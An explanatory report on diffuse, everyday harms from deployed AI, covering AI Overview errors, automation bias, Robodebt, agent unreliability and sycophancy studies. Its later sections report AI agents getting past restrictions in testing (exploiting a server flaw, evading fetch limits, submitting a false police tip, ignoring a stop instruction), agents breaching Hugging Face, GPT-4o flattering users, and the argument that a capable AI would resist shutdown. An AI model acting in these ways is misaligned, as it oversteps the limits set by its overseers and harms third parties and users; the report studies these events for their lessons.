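# Gradual, Mundane Harms from Deployed AI Systems and Why They Are Underrated

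## What is a gradual, mundane harm from AI?

A gradual, mundane harm from AI is damage that builds up through everyday use of systems people already rely on. A single instance can be very small. Late in 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story about a possible lawsuit over the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when Hogan had died. Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that often appears above the search results, read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." A newspaper article about his death appeared directly below it. The example comes from The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

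He lost perhaps a minute, but such errors matter because Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. At the newspaper's request, the start-up Oumi put 4,326 questions from a standard factual test to Google and found the overviews right 91% of the time in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. Oumi estimated from this that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which assumes that every search produces an overview, and most do not. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found overviews for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries sent over 40 days. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour. If 13.7% of those produce an overview and 9% of overviews are wrong, Google gives roughly 7 million wrong answers an hour. This is still a guess, because trending American queries are not a fair sample of all searches, and Google objects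 that the test contains mistakes and does not resemble what people really type.

Xu and colleagues also checked 98,020 separate claims in the overviews against the cited pages and found that 11.0% lacked proper support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, conflicted with one another on 1.4%, and contradicted 2.7%. One overview described the Artemis II crew as orbiting the Moon, but the cited source described a loop around it without entering orbit. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the 11.0% is not an error rate.

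A *deployed system* is an AI system in real use by customers, staff or the public, rather than one still being built or tested. *Mundane harm* is damage from ordinary error, routine use or common misuse of a deployed system, where the system has no hostile aim. Harm is *diffuse* when it is spread across so many people or decisions that no single case looks serious. "Mundane" describes the cause of the harm, which can still be severe. For example, a chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong has made an ordinary error, but the patient may die from it.

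### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 most analysts sorted the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in a way that nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses a system to do wrong, most clearly when the person means harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that these categories capture only the last step in a chain of causes, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which covers harm that arises when a technology changes people's incentives and their relations with one another, even if the technology works as designed and nobody wants the result. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one reading of the history this helped turn a crisis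 into a general war, though they acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. The example suggests that a problem is structural if better behaviour by one person would have left the danger about the same, and an accident or misuse if it would have removed most of the danger.

Google's overviews provide an example of each. The answer about Hogan was an accident, and incremental failure is a long run of such accidents. The Star also describes an experiment by Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, that illustrates everyday misuse. Germain published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship he had made up. A day later, Google also listed him first. His test was harmless, but a seller of quack remedies could use the same trick.

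In the structural example, publishers can lose income even if every overview is accurate. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. In their own sample, at least half of the pages that the overviews cited carried display advertising, so many publishers lose income when they lose clicks. In time, publishers may have less money to produce the pages that the overviews summarise. Most diffuse effects are structural, because they often come from outputs that look fine individually.

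The three headings overlap, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example shows. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Treating the crash as an accident points to better engineering as the remedy, while treating it as a structural problem adds liability law and regulation. Both descriptions are correct, so it is more useful to ask how each heading applies to a case than to assign the case to only one.

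### Decisive and accumulative risk

Interest in gradual harm grew out of earlier work on accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) was an early paper on accidents in machine learning, the method of training software on data instead of writing its rules by hand. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) focused on the breakdown of particular systems. It warned that even the most advanced machine learning is fragile and fails unpredictably, and that these failures would do more damage as the technology spread into cars, hospitals, power plants and financial markets.

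In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished decisive from accumulative risk, and later writers have adopted the distinction. *Decisive risk* is the risk that one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human), ends civilisation or permanently cripples it. *Accumulative risk* builds up through many smaller disruptions or repeated uses, none of them catastrophic alone. In Kasirzadeh's version, the disruptions wear down a society's resilience, meaning its capacity to absorb a shock and recover, until a modest trigger causes a collapse.

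The word has since come to cover harms much smaller than the fall of civilisation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies it to what happens over time between people and the AI systems they use. It describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and breaks no rule. But over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same story, and the user finds it increasingly hard to consider another. The paper presents this as a scenario to investigate and does not claim that it is common. A safety test that graded the replies one at a time would pass them all. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" to mean that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because safety work looks at vivid catastrophes,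 single outputs and identifiable incidents.

The term "accumulative risk" now covers harms ranging from one person's narrowing outlook to the collapse of a state. Good evidence for the smaller harms does not establish the larger ones, and a harm can accumulate for years and be well worth preventing without ever threatening civilisation.

### Takeover does not need a malicious machine either

The standard argument for an AI takeover does not involve a self-aware robot that turns on its makers, so contrasting gradual harms with such a robot is a poor way to introduce them.

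That argument starts from the claim that a system's intelligence and its final goal are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal, including a silly one. It adds that a system can usually pursue nearly any goal better if it stays switched on and gains resources. A capable enough system with a slightly wrong goal therefore has reason to prevent its own shutdown and to take resources that people need. Kasirzadeh retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose only task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It gets rid of humans because they might turn it off and because their bodies contain usable material. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold about the most pessimistic view in the field, write that "the issue is not malice, but indifference" in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*.

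Consciousness can be set aside in the same way. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, argues that the danger rises with a system's capabilities, whether or not it is conscious. He borrows a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which you study a program and conclude that running it will destroy humanity. Learning that the program will also be conscious would not change your prediction. VanRullen allows that consciousness could affect the risk indirectly, since a conscious system might feel empathy and so be safer, or consciousness might be necessary for the highest levels of intelligence.

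Recent events have made parts of the takeover argument less hypothetical. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN expert body, reviewed the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel says that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were present. It does not list hatred or self-awareness as requirements. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and it also found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity.

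The argument for gradual harm requires only a great many users and ordinary, imperfect systems that each do limited damage, whereas the takeover argument requires one agent that pursues a wrong goal and is capable enough to overcome human resistance. Imperfect systems with a great many users already exist, which is a reason to expect some gradual harm with confidence, but we can infer very little from this about how much.

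### The arithmetic of scale

Of the several meanings of "risk" that Kasirzadeh lists, the useful one here is the product of probability and consequence. Her example is a medical chatbot with a 1% chance of giving wrong advice, where the average liability claim is $500,000. The expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. For a system in wide use, a third term enters:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use × size of harm

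Suppose a billion people use an AI system and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously harmed by it. We would expect 100,000 people to be seriously harmed. The one in 10,000 is invented for illustration, but the billion is closer to reality. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the time the International AI Safety Report (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, came out in February.

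A harm this rare is also hard to notice. A tester who followed a thousand of these users would have about a 90% chance of finding none. The expected number of harms also depends on what counts as a use. If the one in 10,000 chance applied to each request, and each person made ten requests a day, the expected number would be a million a day.

The formula gives gross harm, but the fair comparison is with what people would have done otherwise. Xu and colleagues found that the sites Google's overviews cite score higher for credibility than those on the first page of ordinary results (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), so someone who skipped the overview and clicked a result might have read something worse. The formula also assumes that the harms are separate, so that the last does no more damage than the first. Kasirzadeh denies this, because disruptions can weaken a society and make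 later ones more damaging. If that happens, the formula underestimates the total harm.

Expected harm also doesn't depend on whether the damage is scattered or happens all at once. If the serious harm in the example is death, 100,000 scattered deaths count the same as a one in 80,000 chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people alive. Both camps can therefore argue by multiplying small chances by large numbers, and those who worry most about takeover have long done so.

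### What "underrated" has to mean

In this report, a harm is underrated by a named audience if its share of that audience's attention or resources is smaller than its share of expected damage. This claim can be tested only if both shares are stated. The measures of attention and resources depend on the audience, and might be surveys of worry for the public, hearings and bills for lawmakers, papers and grants for researchers, and staff time and safety tests for developers. A harm could easily be underrated by one of these groups and overrated by another.

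The share of damage is harder to estimate because it depends on what else is in the total. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% over the same period as the 100,000 scattered deaths must add 80 million expected deaths to the total, and the scattered deaths then make up about 0.12% of it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million adds only 8,000, and the scattered deaths make up 93%. These two people could agree on every fact about deployed systems, and on how much attention each problem gets, and still disagree about which problem is underrated. Much of the disagreement over mundane harms is about that probability. At 1%, sudden loss of control ranks first by expected deaths, unless the true toll of mundane harm is hundreds of times larger than in this example.

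Li and colleagues avoid the difficulty by claiming only that a harm's low visibility is no reason to take it less seriously. They do not rank accumulative risks above existential ones. Their claim seems right, but it doesn't show that any particular harm gets less attention than it deserves.

Even with extinction left out, AI harms are hard to measure. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) reports the International AI Safety Report's finding that data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for the vast majority of risks. For most mundane harms, nobody can yet calculate the share precisely, so any judgment that they are underrated has to rely on rough estimates of their size. That judgment would not settle where to spend the next pound, which also depends on how much damage the money would prevent. Spending on a large harm that nobody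 knows how to reduce may do less good than spending on a smaller one with a cheap fix.

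## How do ordinary errors in AI systems cause serious harm?

Most AI errors hurt nobody, because someone notices them or because nothing important depends on the output. Several things usually have to go wrong in a row before an error harms someone. The designers give a system the wrong target or bad data, and it produces a wrong output. The person who should check the output accepts it. The organisation uses the same procedure on thousands of people, and its appeals process corrects only a few of the mistakes.

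The chance of harm per use is therefore a product of smaller chances:

people left with a wrong decision = decisions × share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers miss × share of those that no appeal corrects

Suppose a benefits office makes a million decisions a year with a system that is 98% accurate, so 20,000 of them are wrong. If staff catch a fifth of the errors, 16,000 wrong decisions reach the public, and if one in twenty of the people affected appeals and wins, 15,200 are stuck with a wrong decision. Better software is only one way to reduce this harm. Having staff catch four fifths of the errors would help as much as cutting the software's errors by three quarters.

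### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

Many American health systems use software to pick out patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*, the product covered 70 million patients a year in the United States, and the whole market for such tools was 150 million to 200 million.

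The health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed help, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. Cost seems a reasonable stand-in for need, since sick people generally cost more and every insurer records it, but it understated the needs of Black patients. Black patients in the United States have had worse access to care, so they cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The software predicted costs accurately and did not use race as an input. The health systems then treated the low scores of many sick Black patients as a sign that they needed less help.

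At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. Black patients at that cut-off had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues re-ranked patients' records and calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They did not follow the people who missed out, so nobody knows how many became sicker or died as a result.

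Doctors could refer patients with somewhat lower scores, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Patients whom the programme never contacted could hardly appeal, because they had no refusal to challenge. Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey (2022) point out in *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks* that people may never learn that an algorithm made a faulty decision about them. In their survey of more than 6,000 people in five Western countries, 75% used social media but only 41% knew that it relied on AI.

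### Robodebt, a benefits scandal without AI

In 2016 the Australian government began using an automated scheme, which critics named Robodebt, at full scale to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits. The scheme used no machine learning, though it often appears in lists of AI scandals. Its central calculation divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income.

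People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office usually had only a total for the year. The scheme's software compared the two. If they differed and the person did not supply payslips or bank records, the software divided the year's total evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the average as the person's earnings in each. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of Australia's tax year, then lost the job and claimed benefits until June, truthfully reporting no earnings for those months. The software would assume earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight, and the scheme would demand some of the benefit back.

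Officials had matched tax and benefit records for years, and had sometimes averaged incomes by hand, but staff normally investigated a discrepancy before they raised a debt. The new scheme removed most of that investigation. The department had handled about 20,000 of these cases a year, and it now sent as many as 20,000 letters a week. The scheme used simple automation, not AI, to match records, average incomes and produce letters. Ministers and officials chose to accept an average as proof of a debt and to make recipients disprove it.

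In 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing such debts.

People could appeal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. But the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, and the department did not appeal the decision or stop averaging, so the ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. The government did not concede the point in court until November 2019.

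Robodebt shows that simple arithmetic can do serious damage once an organisation removes the checks around it. A learned model's errors could be harder to correct. Anyone who knew the Robodebt formula could refute a debt with payslips and a calculator, but someone given a low score by a model with hundreds of inputs may not be able to tell which input was wrong.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

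Organisations often respond to worries about machine error by leaving the final decision to a person. This works only if the person disagrees when the machine is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt them.

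*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
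| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions helped people, which explains part of the gap, and a real product might be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. But I doubt that rarer errors would make readers more careful, since they came to trust the system after a run of correct answers. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions wrong.

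*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice improved their chances of a correct decision tenfold (presumably in odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold). Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. The same review reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. This is a problem because AI saves the most work where checking is laborious. Explanations from the system do not reliably help, and sometimes they make people trust a wrong answer more. Relying on AI for a long time may also erode the skill needed to check it.

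Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors had a chatbot's assessment of the patient and others did not. A classifier trying to tell the two groups' clinical notes apart did little better than chance, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. It is weaker evidence of how they respond to a wrong assessment, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with what the doctors would have written anyway.

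### How a high average hides unreliability

AI systems fail on easy questions as well as hard ones, which makes reviewers' jobs harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, even the best five models got 2% to 4% of the questions wrong.

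The questions came in families of four close variants. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the variants, the average for the best five models fell to 85.8%, and one of the other models scored only 18.6%. All five of the best models scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they were able to do the tasks but did not do them every time.

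Suppose a hospital tests a system once on each of its sample cases, and it answers 97% correctly. The system sometimes fails on questions that it would have answered correctly a minute earlier or in slightly different words, so the staff can't work out from the trial which answers to check. If they assume that the other 3% were the difficult cases and check only difficult cases, they may miss these errors.

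The test probably makes models look worse than they are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured failures that would look absurd. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text should expect fewer errors. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says leading models improved significantly on the test over the previous six months.

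Inconsistency is a bigger problem for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test built from more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. The researchers gave each agent every task three times under identical conditions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result still broke a safety requirement, and a user who checked only the result would miss this. The researchers did not test the companies' own consumer products, which may do better.

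### A hundred steps at 99%

Long tasks multiply small error rates. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps, any error ruins the task, and errors are independent. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, its chance of completing the task is about 5%. At 99% per step the chance is about 37%, and at 99.9% it is about 90%. Cutting the error rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, would be hard to notice in any single step, but it turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

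The calculation assumes that errors are scattered at random, but real errors tend to cluster. An agent that misreads a spreadsheet in step 3 may get the next 20 steps wrong, while other runs contain no errors at all. With the same average accuracy of 99% per step, more runs then finish without errors than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where an agent gets either every step right or every step wrong, 99% of runs succeed. Clustering makes failed runs less common but worse. It also makes it less useful to have a second copy of the same model check the work, a common safeguard, because the second copy is likely to miss what the first missed.

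The formula also assumes that no errors get fixed. If the agent, or a person watching it, catches and fixes nine errors in ten before they matter, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of success rises from 37% to about 90%. Fixing errors along the way is much of why agents can finish long programming jobs. When a program fails to run, it produces an error message, and the agent can try again.

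Mistakes can be corrected when they can be noticed and undone. A wrong number in a plausible report may go unnoticed, and a payment or a message may be impossible to take back. The pessimistic calculation is more accurate for tasks like these.

### A false tip to the police

Some recent errors of this kind occurred during a developer's own testing and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes cases in which the company's models acted on real websites in ways it had not intended. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past a limit in a tool for fetching web pages.

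On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model filled in the form as a possible witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic, based on the transcript, thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. The company added that further analysis might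 change its view.

An Anthropic model sent what Philadelphia police called a false homicide tip to their website, and no person checked it first. Only a spam filter kept the tip from detectives, and officials did not explain why it was filtered. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police had not known about the tip and called the delay unacceptable.

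According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that a model which cannot complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company's explanation, reported in Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so if training rewards a workaround by mistake, the model may use it again elsewhere. The health-care algorithm had a similar fault, since it used cost as a proxy for need, much as this training used task completion as a proxy for completing the task acceptably. Anthropic also acknowledged that many of the instructions were ambiguous or impossible to follow.

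In one evaluation, testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An agent that relies on a later chance to stop will sometimes complete the action by mistake.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and the police account of the tip is consistent with that. Someone who worries about AI takeover could still reasonably see the workarounds as small examples of a system pursuing a task past the limits people set. Anthropic took the workarounds seriously enough to cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked whether its monitoring could catch such behaviour.

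### Would people have done better?

Medical AI, like Google's overviews, should be compared with what people would do without it, and the human record in medicine is poor. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. A system that made half as many errors would prevent much of this harm, even if it made some errors that no doctor would.

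Putting a doctor in charge of an AI system doesn't automatically combine the strengths of both. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomised 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. The doctors evidently made too little use of good advice, the opposite of automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later randomised trial found a modest gain from GPT-4, and suggests that the value of diagnostic AI depends on how its outputs fit into a doctor's reasoning.

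Breast screening shows that a well-designed process can do better with AI than without it, even if the software is sometimes wrong. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which software sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read most of the sorted scans, and two read the riskiest. In results published in 2025, the AI group had 29% more cancers detected, with no significant rise in false alarms and 44% less reading for the radiologists. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness, so the trial has not yet shown that the AI-assisted process saves lives. But it is a large trial in real clinics, and I would give it more weight than the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, a laboratory study that deliberately planted errors to show what can happen to 27 radiologists'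 readings when the software is wrong.

People tend to make different mistakes from one another, which average error rates don't show. If two doctors each miss 10% of cases independently, they both miss only 1%. If both rely on the same model, they could both miss nearly 10%, because a second opinion would probably repeat the first one's mistake. So a model can be more accurate than the average doctor and still leave some patients less likely to have a mistake caught.

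Shared errors are also easier to fix once someone finds them. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the maker of the health-care software on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Changing the habits of thousands of clinicians would have taken far longer. But no one could fix the bias until researchers compared the scores with patients' actual health, and by then health systems were using the software on tens of millions of people a year.

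## What happens when small effects are repeated across many users?

A Robodebt letter contained a false debt, which someone with the right payslips could disprove. Other harms may not involve any error. Every reply from a chatbot could be accurate, polite and within the rules, yet hundreds of them together could leave a person lonelier, less skilled or more set in a mistaken view.

Small effects can add up across people or build up within one person. If a homework tool makes every pupil in a country slightly worse at arithmetic in the first week and does nothing after that, the total loss is large. If an assistant makes one user a little more suspicious of friends every day, the harm to that user may become serious, even if the assistant harms nobody else. A trial that compares two groups once can reveal the homework tool's effect, but researchers have to follow the same people over time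 to detect the assistant's.

### How acceptable replies could build up

Repetition makes an effect grow within a person only if some of it lasts from one use to the next. If each use shifts someone's outlook by a small amount *e*, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next use, then after many uses the total approaches

total shift = e / (1 − r)

If half of the shift remains from one use to the next, the total never exceeds twice the effect of a single use. The limit is ten times that effect if 90% remains, and a hundred times if 99% remains. The total grows without limit only if none of the shift fades.

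The formula assigns every use the same effect. A user who tires of flattery would be less affected by later replies, but a system that adapts to its user might have a stronger effect over time. Li and colleagues explain how this could happen by comparing chatbots with social media feeds. A feed records what people click on and reorders existing posts. Users tell a chatbot what they want, what they fear and why they disliked its last suggestion, and it can write a new answer to fit. If memory is switched on, details and mistaken assumptions from one session can shape the next. People also ask the same assistant about work, shopping and their marriage, so something they disclose for one purpose can affect advice about another.

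Li and colleagues hypothesize a process they call "feedback-loop tightening". In one of their examples, an assistant's agreement encourages a user to come back and disclose more, and the disclosures reveal insecurities that a system with a concealed objective could exploit. Some evidence supports individual steps, but no study has demonstrated the whole sequence.

### Why such harms are hard to see

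Trajectory neglect, the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use, has three causes according to Li and colleagues.

Gradual harms are underrated partly because they are less visible. Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and show it to a journalist, but a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgment leaves no such record. These harms are also hard to attribute to a chatbot, because people bring their own troubles to it. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, it may have contributed, or they may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Finally, gradual harms take more work to measure. Researchers can test a model's outputs with a target behaviour and a scoring rule, but to study people they must choose an outcome, a starting point and a duration. An average can hide harm to a subgroup, but researchers who check many subgroups will, by chance,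 find some that appear to be harmed.

These reasons explain how a harm could go unnoticed, but they are not evidence that any particular harm exists, since an undetected harm can look the same as no harm. Li and colleagues use social media research to decide what to measure, not to prove anything about AI. One study they cite found that people who won approval online for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it, so researchers should check how a chatbot's approval changes what users ask next. In another, the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and absent for the rest, which is a reason to look beyond the average user.

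The worst reported cases do follow the pattern that Li and colleagues describe. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), a position paper, reports families' accounts of weeks of mounting reliance on a chatbot, withdrawal, lost sleep and growing grandiosity, sometimes ending in involuntary hospitalisation or jail. A single catastrophic reply was rarely to blame. These accounts are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how common such breakdowns are or how many of the people would have become ill anyway.

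### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, OpenAI noted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

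The cause was a feedback loop in training, through which many users' small preferences shaped a model that then answered everyone. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

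Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But it did well on standard tests, the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company released it. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how interactions evolve over time. This is a clear example of trajectory neglect at a developer. It isn't evidence of cumulative harm to users, because the episode lasted less than a week and OpenAI's account includes no measure of harm. The change was sudden enough for the company to recognise it within two days. A model that became slightly more flattering every month might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

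The best evidence for effects on users comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. The people with chatbots had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Over that period, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

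The difference in satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). If you picked one person at random from each group, the neutral chatbot's user would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, so nobody could spot the effect in an individual. It could still matter across a population. Suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve and the lowest 5% of people are in real difficulty. Moving everyone down by 0.2 standard deviations would put 7.4% below the same line, or 24,000 more people per million. This assumes that the shift is real, lasts and affects everyone equally. Ibrahim and colleagues did find that their main effects were not concentrated in people with weak social ties or high trust in AI.

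Other results from the same experiment don't fit well with the idea that effects accumulate. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as those with the neutral one. They did not become less intellectually humble, and did not feel significantly less understood by other people. They were more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice, but this difference appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a one-time change than a gradual one. One exception was that people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew faster if the chatbot was sycophantic. The chatbot's memory cannot explain this, because the researchers reset the chatbot after each conversation.

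The satisfaction result is also tentative. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed the measure in advance as exploratory. The people without a chatbot did not complete the weekly surveys, so the experiment cannot show whether sycophantic AI is worse for social satisfaction than no AI. The neutral chatbot was also unusually neutral because a second pass through the model removed any affirming language, so the gap between two ordinary commercial chatbots would probably be smaller.

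However, users may not choose the less flattering chatbot. In a separate experiment by the same team, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of chatbot, unlabeled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they did not rate its advice as more useful. A company that trains on user preferences will therefore tend to get more sycophancy unless it corrects for it.

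### Companionship and loneliness

Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that, after adjustment for other factors, these users had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness than other young people. The difference in probability is smaller than 70%. If a quarter of the other young people reported high loneliness, about 36% of those who used AI as a companion would.

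The survey cannot show that AI companions make people lonely. The researchers warn that lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may affect social life, or something else may explain the link. For example, young people with weaker in-person friendships were lonelier, and they may also be more likely to try an AI companion. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) adds that the survey used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, so the 33% figure is also rough.

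Randomised evidence is less worrying. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned people to different ways of interacting with a chatbot and different types of conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but they may have been unhappier to begin with.

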